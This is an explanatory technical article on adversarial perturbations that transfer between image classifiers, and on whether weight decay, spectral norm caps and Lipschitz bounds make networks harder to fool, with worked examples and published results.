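# Weight norms and model capacity as a defence against transferred adversarial perturbations

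## What does it mean for a perturbation to transfer, and why might small weights stop it?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The model is usually a neural network that classifies images, and the change is one a person can't see. A perturbation made for one model often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported that a perturbation made for one network can fool another trained on different images. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot see inside a model can prepare the perturbation on a different one.

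One simple proposed defence is to keep the model's weights small during training, or to limit its capacity, meaning how complex a function it can fit. Experimental results conflict on whether this works. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) found that strongly regularised models, whose training penalises complexity heavily, were harder to fool than weakly regularised models of the same kind. But in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that deep image networks resisted transferred perturbations better with less weight decay, the standard method of keeping weights small.

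### The perturbation and its budget

The model receives $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the input and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The attacker may use any $\delta$ whose norm is at most a small budget $\varepsilon$. Most experiments use one of two norms. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker can change every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ at once.

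Budgets in the L2 and L-infinity norms can't be compared directly. Zimmer and Karame use an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets each 8-bit colour value change by up to eight of its 255 steps. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each made up of 3,072 such values. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore has an L2 length of about 1.74.

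The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took an image that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and computed the input gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction that most increases the network's loss (its measure of error). They then moved every pixel by 0.007 in that direction:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

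A step of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image in GoogLeNet's number format, was enough to change the classification from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with these labels. Under an L2 budget, the corresponding step is the gradient rescaled to length $\varepsilon$.

### A transfer attack from start to finish

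Goodfellow and colleagues could read GoogLeNet's gradients. Demontis and colleagues instead consider an attacker who knows what form the input takes (pixels, say) but not the training data, the type of model or its weights, and who cannot query the model. Because this attacker cannot read the gradients of the model under attack, called the target, they build a stand-in, called the surrogate.

The attacker first collects examples that resemble the target's training set, ideally from the same source, and then trains a surrogate on them. In one experiment on telling handwritten eights from nines, Demontis and colleagues trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others, and they did not use the target to label the surrogate's images. The surrogate need not be the same kind of model as the target. In these tests, perturbations computed on linear classifiers fooled random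 forests, which are collections of decision trees and have no gradients.

The attacker has full access to the surrogate and can follow its gradients. The algorithm starts from the clean image, takes a step that raises the surrogate's loss, brings the perturbation back within the budget if it exceeds it, and repeats until the loss stops rising. This typically took about a hundred rounds. The attacker then submits the perturbed image to the target without further changes and gets no feedback to guide a second attempt.

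Attackers need surprisingly little data to train a surrogate. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the attacker's images produced perturbations that transferred about as well as those from surrogates trained on the full set. A more common obstacle than a lack of data is that a perturbation refined over many rounds tends to overfit to the surrogate's architecture. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) describes a standard remedy: resizing and padding the image at random in each round so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact alignment. Attackers also compute one perturbation against several surrogates. Zimmer and Karame use ten, with various architectures.

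Transfer attacks differ from white-box and query attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and gradients, so no surrogate is needed. In a query attack, the attacker can't see the weights but can send inputs to the target and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs, which may be full class probabilities or only the top label. For instance, Zimmer and Karame's query attacker runs a random search over square patches and may make 500 queries. Some hybrid attacks start from a surrogate and then refine the result with queries.

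*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks, which are attacks without access to the target's weights, and uses query access as one of its main criteria for classifying them. Its example of an attacker without query access is a malware author who must evade a victim's detector without being able to test against it. Suya, Suri and colleagues regard this as the hardest setting for the attacker. A defence can also help in one setting and do harm in another. In Zimmer and Karame's experiments, lowering the learning rate protected models against transferred attacks but generally made them more vulnerable to query-based attacks.

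### Weight decay, and two meanings of capacity

A neural network learns by gradient descent. At each step the training program works out how the loss depends on every weight and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero. Leaving out momentum, a term that carries part of each step over into the next, the update that Zimmer and Karame use is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\nabla_\theta L + \lambda\theta_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\nabla_\theta L$$

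Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. At the default settings, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, each step multiplies the weights by 0.99995 before adding the correction from the data. Ten thousand such steps with no correction would shrink the weights to about 61% of their starting size. In real training, the corrections counteract this shrinkage, and a larger $\lambda$ favours smaller weights.

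Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss and then running ordinary gradient descent gives the same update, so many papers use "weight decay" and "L2 regularisation" interchangeably. The two are not equivalent for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

"Capacity" is a less precise term. Demontis and colleagues, who mostly speak of complexity, say it can be reduced by giving the model fewer parameters or by making the parameters smaller. In their digit experiment, the high-complexity and low-complexity neural networks had the same two hidden layers of 50 units, and so the same number of parameters, and differed only in weight decay (zero against 0.01). They warn that such comparisons make sense only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, since a linear classifier with large gradients is not necessarily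 easier to fool than a neural network with small ones.

Some early experiments reduced parameter count and weight size together. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) reported that one small model, with about a hundredth of the parameters of their comparison network, had good robustness to several white-box attacks. They trained it with weight decay and with adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training set. That result alone doesn't show how much of the robustness came from the small parameter count and how much from the small weights.

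### The case for small weights

In a linear model, which scores an input as $w \cdot x + b$, a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that with $n$ inputs, an average weight magnitude of $m$ and an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift is $\varepsilon m n$, so halving the weights halves the worst case. This limit applies to every perturbation within the budget, including one computed on another model, so the defender would not need to know the surrogate or guess the attack. Galloway and colleagues promoted weight decay for much the same reason, as protection against perturbations that a model has not met in training. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, described the idea geometrically. In their linear classifiers of handwritten digits, stronger regularisation left the images farther,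 on average, from the boundary between the classes, but there were more errors on the training set. That measurement did not involve a surrogate. A smaller shift in the score also need not mean fewer changed labels, because weight decay can shrink the scores as well.

### Whose weights are small?

Two models take part in a transfer attack, and "regularisation reduces transfer" is an incomplete claim until it says which of them is regularised.

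The defender controls only the target, while the attacker controls the surrogate. Zimmer and Karame study this case by varying how the target is trained and leaving the ten surrogates at default settings. Small weights in the surrogate may help the attacker. Demontis and colleagues found that regularised targets were harder to fool, but also that perturbations from strongly regularised surrogates fooled other models more often, on average, than those from weakly regularised ones. Citing only one of these findings can make regularisation look like only a defence or only a help to the attacker.

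Perturbations can transfer more easily when both models are regularised. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, trained groups of three ResNet-18 networks (a common 18-layer image classifier) with a cap on the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. They computed perturbations on one network and tried them on the others in the group. As they tightened the cap, each network became more robust individually, but a perturbation that fooled one became more likely to fool the others. This is a problem for an ensemble, where one designer trains all the members. It is weaker evidence about an outside attacker, who can train a surrogate with no cap.

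### Counting the images that transfer

That last result sounds contradictory, and the reason it is not lies in how the papers count. They use at least three measures.

Transfer robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the target still answers as it should after a transferred perturbation. Zimmer and Karame report this figure and define the attack's success rate as one minus it. Their formula compares the target's answers before and after the perturbation, so an image that the target misclassifies the same way both times counts as robust. Other authors compare the answer after the perturbation with the true label, which makes little difference for an accurate model.

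The joint transfer rate, which Zimmer and Karame use in their theory, is the share of all inputs that both models classify correctly when clean and both misclassify when perturbed. The conditional transfer rate counts the same inputs, but as a share of only those that both models classify correctly when clean and the surrogate misclassifies when perturbed. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prefer the conditional rate because the joint rate also depends on both models' accuracy and on how well the attack works on the surrogate, which makes it hard to compare transfer itself between settings.

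Suppose that two models classify 100 clean images correctly, first without regularisation and then with both models regularised. The counts below are invented.

| | Neither regularised | Both regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fools the surrogate | 90 | 40 |
| Attack fools both models | 54 | 32 |
| Attack fools the target only | 2 | 1 |
| Target fooled in total | 56 | 33 |
| Transfer robust accuracy | 44% | 67% |
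| Joint transfer rate | 54% | 32% |
| Conditional transfer rate | 60% (54 of 90) | 80% (32 of 40) |

The conditional rate rises from 60% to 80% while the number of images on which the target fails drops from 56 to 33. Regularisation made the surrogate much harder to fool, so fewer perturbations were left to transfer, but a larger share of them did. The second pair would therefore look worse in a paper that reports only the conditional rate and better in one that reports only robust accuracy.

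The joint and conditional rates can diverge like this only if the surrogate changes. If the defender regularises the target alone and clean accuracy holds, the attack still fools the surrogate on the same 90 images, so the two rates must rise or fall together. The 33 in the right-hand column is also less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on an attack that fooled the surrogate on only 40 images. If an attacker found a stronger method that fooled the regularised surrogate on 90 images again, and the conditional rate were still 80%, the attack would fool the target on at least 72.

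## How do weight norms limit a model's sensitivity to its input?

Small weights limit how far a perturbation can move a model's scores. This limit is exact for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it is only an upper bound, sometimes so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. In both cases, the right norm for the weights depends on which norm is used to limit the attacker's perturbation.

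### The exact limit for a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier chooses a class by the sign of its score, $w \cdot x + b$. The attacker wants the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the shift in that score, $w \cdot \delta$.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full $\varepsilon$, so pixel $i$ adds $\varepsilon |w_i|$ to the shift. The total is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. Under an L2 budget the pixels share one allowance, and the attacker does best by spending it in proportion to the weights. The shift is then $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm of the weights. One formula covers both cases:

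$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*, \qquad \lVert w \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert z \rVert \le 1} w \cdot z$$

Mathematicians call $\lVert w \rVert_*$ the dual norm. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs. If the mean absolute weight is 0.05, the L1 norm of the weights is 39.2, and an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can shift the weighted sum of the inputs by up to 3.92. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.14. The attacker's perturbation is 28 times as effective because all 784 contributions have the same sign. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image size.

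A defender who wants to limit the worst shift should therefore penalise the dual norm, which is the L1 norm of the weights for L-infinity perturbations and the L2 norm for L2 perturbations. Weight decay penalises the L2 norm, so it is a poor match for the L-infinity budgets in many transfer experiments. For example, a vector of 784 weights of 0.05 each and a vector with one weight of 1.4 and 783 zeros both have an L2 norm of 1.4, so weight decay penalises them equally. But an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can shift the first classifier's score by up to 3.92 and the second's by only 0.14. Weight decay limits the L1 norm only loosely, because with $n$ inputs the L1 norm can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times the L2 norm.

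### Regularisation as training against disturbed data

The dual norm also appears in a theorem about support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with a penalty on the norm of their weights. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proved that training with this penalty is equivalent to training without it on data that an opponent has perturbed in the worst possible way.

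Their training loss is the hinge loss. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, it is $\max(1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b),\, 0)$, which is zero for a sample well on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line as the sample moves towards the wrong side. The theorem equates two training problems:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert_* \le c}\ \sum_i \max\bigl(1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b),\, 0\bigr)$$

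$$\min_{w,b}\ c\lVert w \rVert + \sum_i \max\bigl(1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b),\, 0\bigr)$$

In the first problem, the opponent disturbs the training samples by $\delta_i$, with the total size of the disturbances limited to $c$. The second problem replaces the opponent with a penalty of strength $c$. An L1 penalty corresponds to disturbances measured in L-infinity, as in the single-image calculation.

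The proof holds the weights $w$ fixed. Disturbing sample $i$ raises its loss by at most $\lVert w \rVert \lVert \delta_i \rVert_*$, so a total budget of $c$ can add at most $c\lVert w \rVert$. The opponent can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified sample, because its loss is already positive and all of the disturbance adds to it.

The theorem requires training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly, because its proof relies on there being a misclassified sample for every choice of weights. For separable data, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This exception matters for support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, because they map the data into a space where the classes are always separable.

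For security, the theorem's most important condition is that the whole training set shares one perturbation budget $c$. An attacker on a deployed model can instead change every image by the full $\varepsilon$. Covering 10,000 training images at 0.1 each would take $c = 1{,}000$, and a penalty that strong could outweigh the loss from the data. With a separate budget for each sample, the exact worst-case loss is $\sum_i \max(1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) + \varepsilon\lVert w \rVert,\, 0)$. Here the norm is inside the hinge, so a sample far enough from the boundary adds nothing to the loss, however large the weights are. Training on that loss is a form of adversarial training and gives different weights from an ordinary penalty. Xu and colleagues say that norm regularisation does well when the disturbance is like noise "rather than adversarial". Their result shows that weight penalties provide some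 robustness, but the strength of the penalty doesn't translate directly into a budget per image.

### From one layer to many

The Lipschitz constant measures the sensitivity of a deep network, which has no single weight vector. It is the smallest number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. For one layer, $Wx + b$, it equals the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The bias $b$ does not affect it because $b$ adds the same amount to every output.

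The weight layers are separated by activation functions, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU cannot increase the distance between two points, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Some other activations, such as the sigmoid, shrink distances. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the sigmoid a constant of 1/4, correcting a published value of 1.

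If the first layer stretches a difference by at most a factor of 3 and the second by at most 2, together they stretch it by at most 6. For a plain chain of $K$ layers with ReLU between them,

$$L \le \lVert W_1 \rVert_2 \times \lVert W_2 \rVert_2 \times \cdots \times \lVert W_K \rVert_2$$

Szegedy and colleagues used this product in the paper that first reported transfer, and found very large values for the networks they examined.

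*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) includes two more rules that modern image networks need. First, when two branches add their outputs, their constants also add. A residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, therefore has a bound of one plus the block's constant. Second, batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from the training data, acts at test time as another linear layer. Its constant is its largest rescaling factor, which can be large even where the neighbouring weights are small.

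### The safe radius

A limit on how far the scores can move becomes a guarantee about the label once the margin is known, that is, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole vector of scores by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. To close the gap as fast as possible, it must lower the winning score and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sqrt{2}$ each. The gap then shrinks by $\sqrt{2}\,L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. With a margin of $M$, no L2 perturbation shorter than

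$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the label. If the top two scores are 7 and 2 and $L$ is 10, the radius is about 0.35.

The numerical factor in the certified radius depends on the norm. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general form of the radius as $M / (2^{1/q} L)$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$ and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant with both the input and the scores measured in the $p$-norm. For L-infinity the factor is 2, because one score can fall by the full amount while another rises by as much. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable, so in practice a safe upper bound replaces $L$, which makes the radius smaller. The product of layer norms needs computing only once for a finished network, and each certificate then takes a single pass of the image through the network.

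Like the limit for linear models, this guarantee covers transferred perturbations, because the derivation uses only the length of $\delta$ and not its origin. A defender can count the test images that the model classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the attack budget. Under any attack within that budget, on any surrogate, the model still classifies at least that many images correctly.

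Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate guarantees a stable label but not a correct one, so a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the radius. A small radius also does not prove that a model is easy to fool. The certificate covers the worst direction for the target model, and a perturbation computed on another model may point in a much less harmful direction. A model can therefore resist many transferred perturbations that are longer than its certified radius.

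### How loose the guarantee is

If each of 18 layers has a spectral norm of 2, the product is $2^{18}$, or 262,144. With a margin of 5, the safe radius is then about 0.0000135. The smallest change to one value of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the certificate does not cover even that change. If the norms were 1.1, the product would be about 5.6 and the radius about 0.64.

The product of the layers' spectral norms overstates the network's true Lipschitz constant when the directions that the layers stretch most do not line up. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. ReLU widens the gap because it outputs zero for any negative input, which removes small changes that the bound counts in full.

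Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the Lipschitz bound was for a small image network trained without any control on its norms. Their upper bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find. The median certified radius, within which the label is guaranteed not to change, was 0.012. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, needed a median length of 0.97, about 80 times the certified radius. After they trained the same network to have a small Lipschitz bound relative to its margins, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, and the typical gap between the certified radius and the length DeepFool needed fell to a factor of 1.7. Much of the looseness therefore comes from training that doesn't control the bound.

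The margin must be even larger when an L2 certificate has to cover an L-infinity attack. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to about 1.74, so the certificate needs a margin of at least 2.46 even with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Much of this protection is wasted, because an L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains many perturbations that the L-infinity attacker may not use, such as a large change to a single pixel. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same budget allows an L2 length of up to about 12.2.

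The improved network of Tsuzuku and colleagues shows the same penalty in practice. Its median L2 radius of 1.02 guarantees protection only up to about 0.036 in L-infinity. Kolter and Wong had certified an L-infinity budget of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples on the same architecture, using a slower method designed for that norm.

### Ways to keep the norms small

Methods for controlling weight norms differ in how they change a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm. The table shows each method applied to a layer with singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5. The shrinkage rate of 5% is exaggerated for clarity, and the caps are set at 1.

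| Method | Singular values afterwards | Firm ceiling on the spectral norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, one step | 2.85, 0.95, 0.475 | Not with most optimisers |
| Spectral regularisation, one step | 2.85, 1, 0.5 | No |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.33, 0.17 | Yes, apart from estimation error |
| Parseval penalty, if it converges | 1, 1, 1 | Only approximately in practice |
| Hard cap | 1, 1, 0.5 | Yes, apart from approximation error |

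Weight decay is the least targeted of these. It penalises the sum of the squared singular values, which is 100 both for a layer with a hundred singular values of 1 and for a layer with a single nonzero singular value of 10. However, the first layer contributes a factor of 1 to the product bound and the second a factor of 10. Weight decay also does not normally cap the singular values, because a strong enough gradient from the data can keep increasing them.

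Muon, an optimiser that limits the spectral norm of each update to the learning rate, is an exception. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) explains that a weight matrix trained with Muon stops growing when weight decay cancels the largest possible update, at a spectral norm of $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, each matrix's spectral norm is limited to 10, but the product of these norms across 18 layers can still reach $10^{18}$.

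Spectral regularisation, which Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017, shrinks only the largest singular value. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced a year later for image generators, divides the whole matrix by its spectral norm. Both need an estimate of that norm at every training step, usually from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. One round per step is usually enough, because the weights change little between steps and the previous estimate is a good starting point. But small errors compound across layers. In the largest models of Newhouse and colleagues, normalised weights exceeded their cap by around 10%, and a 10% excess in each of 18 layers would multiply the bound by 5.6.

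Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017 as a defence against adversarial examples, aim for weight matrices that preserve lengths. Such a matrix is orthogonal, with $W^\top W = I$, and all its singular values are 1. The training loss for each layer gains the penalty

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert W^\top W - I \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\beta$ sets the strength. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on this penalty alone, with both $\beta$ and the step size at one half, turns each singular value $\sigma$ into $1.5\sigma - 0.5\sigma^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Convergence is fast if the matrix starts with a spectral norm of at most 1, but repeating the process after every weight update would be too expensive. Parseval training therefore takes only a few steps each time, while the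 classification loss pulls the weights away again, and the result is close to orthogonal without a strict guarantee. Miyato and colleagues also objected to the aim itself: forcing all the singular values towards 1 removes information that a layer could store in their differences.

Stricter methods prevent that pull. In one family, the optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and the network uses $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. Another changes the update rule so that the weight matrix stays orthogonal after each step. Hard caps reduce only the singular values above a chosen limit, which gives the layer more freedom than orthogonality does.

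Capping weight norms may not make a network harder to fool. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared several methods using a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They attacked each network directly with Carlini and Wagner's white-box method and recorded its percentage accuracy at three L2 perturbation sizes.

| L2 perturbation size | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral regularisation | Lipschitz-margin training |
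|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.4 |
| 0.2 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 86.9 |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 17.9 | 20.4 | 55.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 17.7 |

The first three networks are almost equally weak, although two of the methods target layer norms much more precisely than weight decay does. Tsuzuku and colleagues partly attribute this to batch normalisation, whose rescaling can cancel the constraints on adjacent weights. Their own method, Lipschitz-margin training, includes batch normalisation layers in the bound. It also adds $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to the score of every wrong class during training, so the correct class must win by a margin that would certify a radius of $c$. At a perturbation size of 0.5, the resulting network was more than twice as accurate as the others, though it was about two points less accurate on clean images. The attack was white-box, so the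 results don't measure the gain against transferred perturbations.

The radius formula shows why the training objective has to include the margin. Dividing every score by ten divides both $M$ and $L$ by ten, so $L$ falls but the radius does not change. A larger margin alone does not imply a larger radius either. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that common losses such as cross-entropy enlarge the gap between scores without necessarily moving the decision boundary away from the data.

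### The price of a strict bound

Newhouse and colleagues tested how much accuracy a network loses under a strict bound. They compared seven methods of constraining the weights of a small CIFAR-10 network with three weight layers, trained with Muon each time. The methods were weight decay, spectral regularisation, spectral normalisation, a projection that pushes all singular values towards 1 (as Parseval training does), and three of their own. Two of these, the soft and hard spectral caps, limit all singular values at once. The third, the spectral hammer, resets only the largest singular value at each step and failed to hold the norm at its target.

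Spectral normalisation and the two caps gave the best trade-off between loss and Lipschitz bound. Their accuracy was within one percentage point of weight decay's, with lower bounds, and the other methods were within four points. In a wider sweep of about 2,400 training runs, which also included small transformers, weight decay and spectral normalisation reached better results at lower bounds with Muon than with AdamW, the more common optimiser.

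They then attacked two of the small networks, both with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The network trained with Muon and a soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. As the L2 budget grew, accuracy fell more slowly in the network with the lower bound. The two networks differ in optimiser as well as in norm control, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cap. Their clean accuracy is also low for CIFAR-10.

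The sensitivity of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, is harder to bound. Their attention layers mix the representations of different words in proportions that they compute from the input. Inputs therefore multiply other inputs, so if the inputs are unbounded, no finite Lipschitz constant exists, however small the weights are. Newhouse and colleagues rescaled attention, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average and removed the usual normalisation layers. With these changes, a two-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare's text reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2.

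The results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters. These models learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text, and accuracy is the share of tokens they predicted correctly.

| Weight constraint | Largest norm allowed per layer | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard baseline) | – | 0.7 billion | None | 39.4% |
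| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% |
| Hard cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% |
| Soft cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 0.7 billion | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 2.8 billion | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

With a cap of 1, the bound was small enough to be informative, but the model lost nearly half the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline required a cap of 16 and four times as many training tokens, and the bound rose to $10^{264}$, which makes the safe radius effectively zero. The bound grows so large because attention's sensitivity increases with the size of the numbers entering it. When layers can enlarge those numbers, each attention layer receives larger inputs than the last, and the effects multiply. In 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those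 of convolutional image networks.

Although the bound was $10^{264}$, the constrained model's largest internal activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens of ordinary text was only 160, against 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from its worst case, and tighter methods of calculation might lower the bound. But an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary text doesn't contain, so small activations on a typical batch don't guarantee robustness.

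## Why can a network with small weights still be easy to fool?

Small weights limit how far a perturbation can move a network's scores, but they can shrink the margin between the scores by as much, which leaves the network as easy to fool as before. In layers with batch normalisation, the size of the weights has no effect on the output. For some kinds of data, training provably settles on a low-norm network that a small perturbation can fool, although more robust networks would fit the same data.

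### Halving every weight

A linear classifier without a bias chooses between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$. Halving $w$ halves every score but doesn't change its sign. The shortest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary has length $|w \cdot x| / \lVert w \rVert_2$, which stays the same because the numerator and denominator both halve. The same holds for a classifier with a bias if the bias is also halved.

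ReLU networks without biases behave in the same way, because halving a ReLU's input halves its output. Galloway and colleagues show that multiplying every weight in such a network of $l$ layers by $c$ multiplies every score by $c^l$. Halving the weights of a three-layer network therefore divides all its scores by eight, but the highest score is still the highest. The rescaled network gives the same answer as the original to every input, including inputs with transferred perturbations, and its certified radius doesn't change.

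The norm can even fall without changing the scores. Suppose the two layers of a ReLU network have weights with L2 norms of 8 and 2. Halving the first layer and doubling the second leaves the scores unchanged, but the sum of the squared weights drops from 68 to 32. This lowers the weight decay penalty as much as an equal drop in the sum that also makes the network less sensitive.

Weight decay does change where training puts the boundary, because the loss depends on the size of the scores. In logistic regression, a correctly classified example with a score of 6 adds about 0.0025 to the loss. Halving the weights reduces the score to 3, and the example then adds about 0.049, roughly 20 times as much. With small weights, examples that are already well on the correct side therefore continue to affect the boundary. Galloway and colleagues found that under weight decay, the weight vector of a logistic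 classifier ends up close to the difference between the average images of the two classes.

This shift in the boundary can improve robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images, and 99% after a white-box attack that changed each pixel's value by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Galloway and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier with strong L2 weight decay and got about 4% errors on clean images and 64% under the same attack. An equally strong L1 penalty, which matches the attack's L-infinity limit, lowered the error under attack to 43%. Rescaling the weights alone can't change an error rate, so the gain must have come from the boundary's new position.

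### A gradient that grows while the boundary stays put

Researchers often use the norm of the input gradient as a quick measure of how easy a model is to fool. In logistic regression, a correctly classified point with score $s$ has a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, and the norm of its input gradient is

$$\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2 = \frac{\lVert w \rVert_2}{1 + e^{s}}$$

The table follows one point with a score of 6 as the weights and the bias halve again and again.

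| Weight norm | Score | Input-gradient norm | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.005 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.047 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.091 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.080 | 3 |

The first halving of the weights makes the input gradient almost ten times as large, although the boundary hasn't moved. The gradient is tiny at first because the model is so confident that a small change in the input barely affects the loss. Smaller weights make the model less confident, so the loss becomes more sensitive to the input. Once the score falls below about 1.28, shrinking the weights further makes the gradient smaller.

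For a misclassified point with a score of −6, the first halving instead lowers the gradient norm from about 2.0 to 0.95. Rescaling can therefore raise or lower the average gradient norm over a test set, depending on how many images the model gets right and how confidently. Very large weights can also make the gradient so small that an attack relying on it stalls, which is a form of gradient masking.

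The gradient of the score is misleading in the other direction. For a linear classifier, its norm equals the weight norm, so halving the weights reduces it from 2 to 1 and makes the classifier look more robust. Dividing the score by the norm of its gradient gives the true distance, 3, in every case. For a deep network this ratio is only an estimate, because the gradient changes as the input moves, but it is still unaffected by rescaling the scores.

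### Weight decay under batch normalisation

Most modern image networks contain layers whose output doesn't depend on the scale of their weights. In a layer with batch normalisation, each unit first computes $w \cdot x$ and then outputs

$$\gamma\,\frac{w \cdot x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

before the activation function. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $w \cdot x$ over a batch of training data, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ separately. If $w$ doubles, so do $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the factor of two cancels. At test time $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed numbers, but they come from the trained weights and already include their scale.

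Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that an L2 penalty on the weights of a normalized layer shrinks them without making the function simpler, because the network still computes the same thing. But the scale of the weights does affect how fast the layer learns. When the weights halve, the gradient with respect to them doubles, and a step of a given size turns the weight vector twice as far. Halving the weights therefore quadruples the effective learning rate, which is $\eta / \lVert w \rVert_2^2$, where $\eta$ is the nominal rate.

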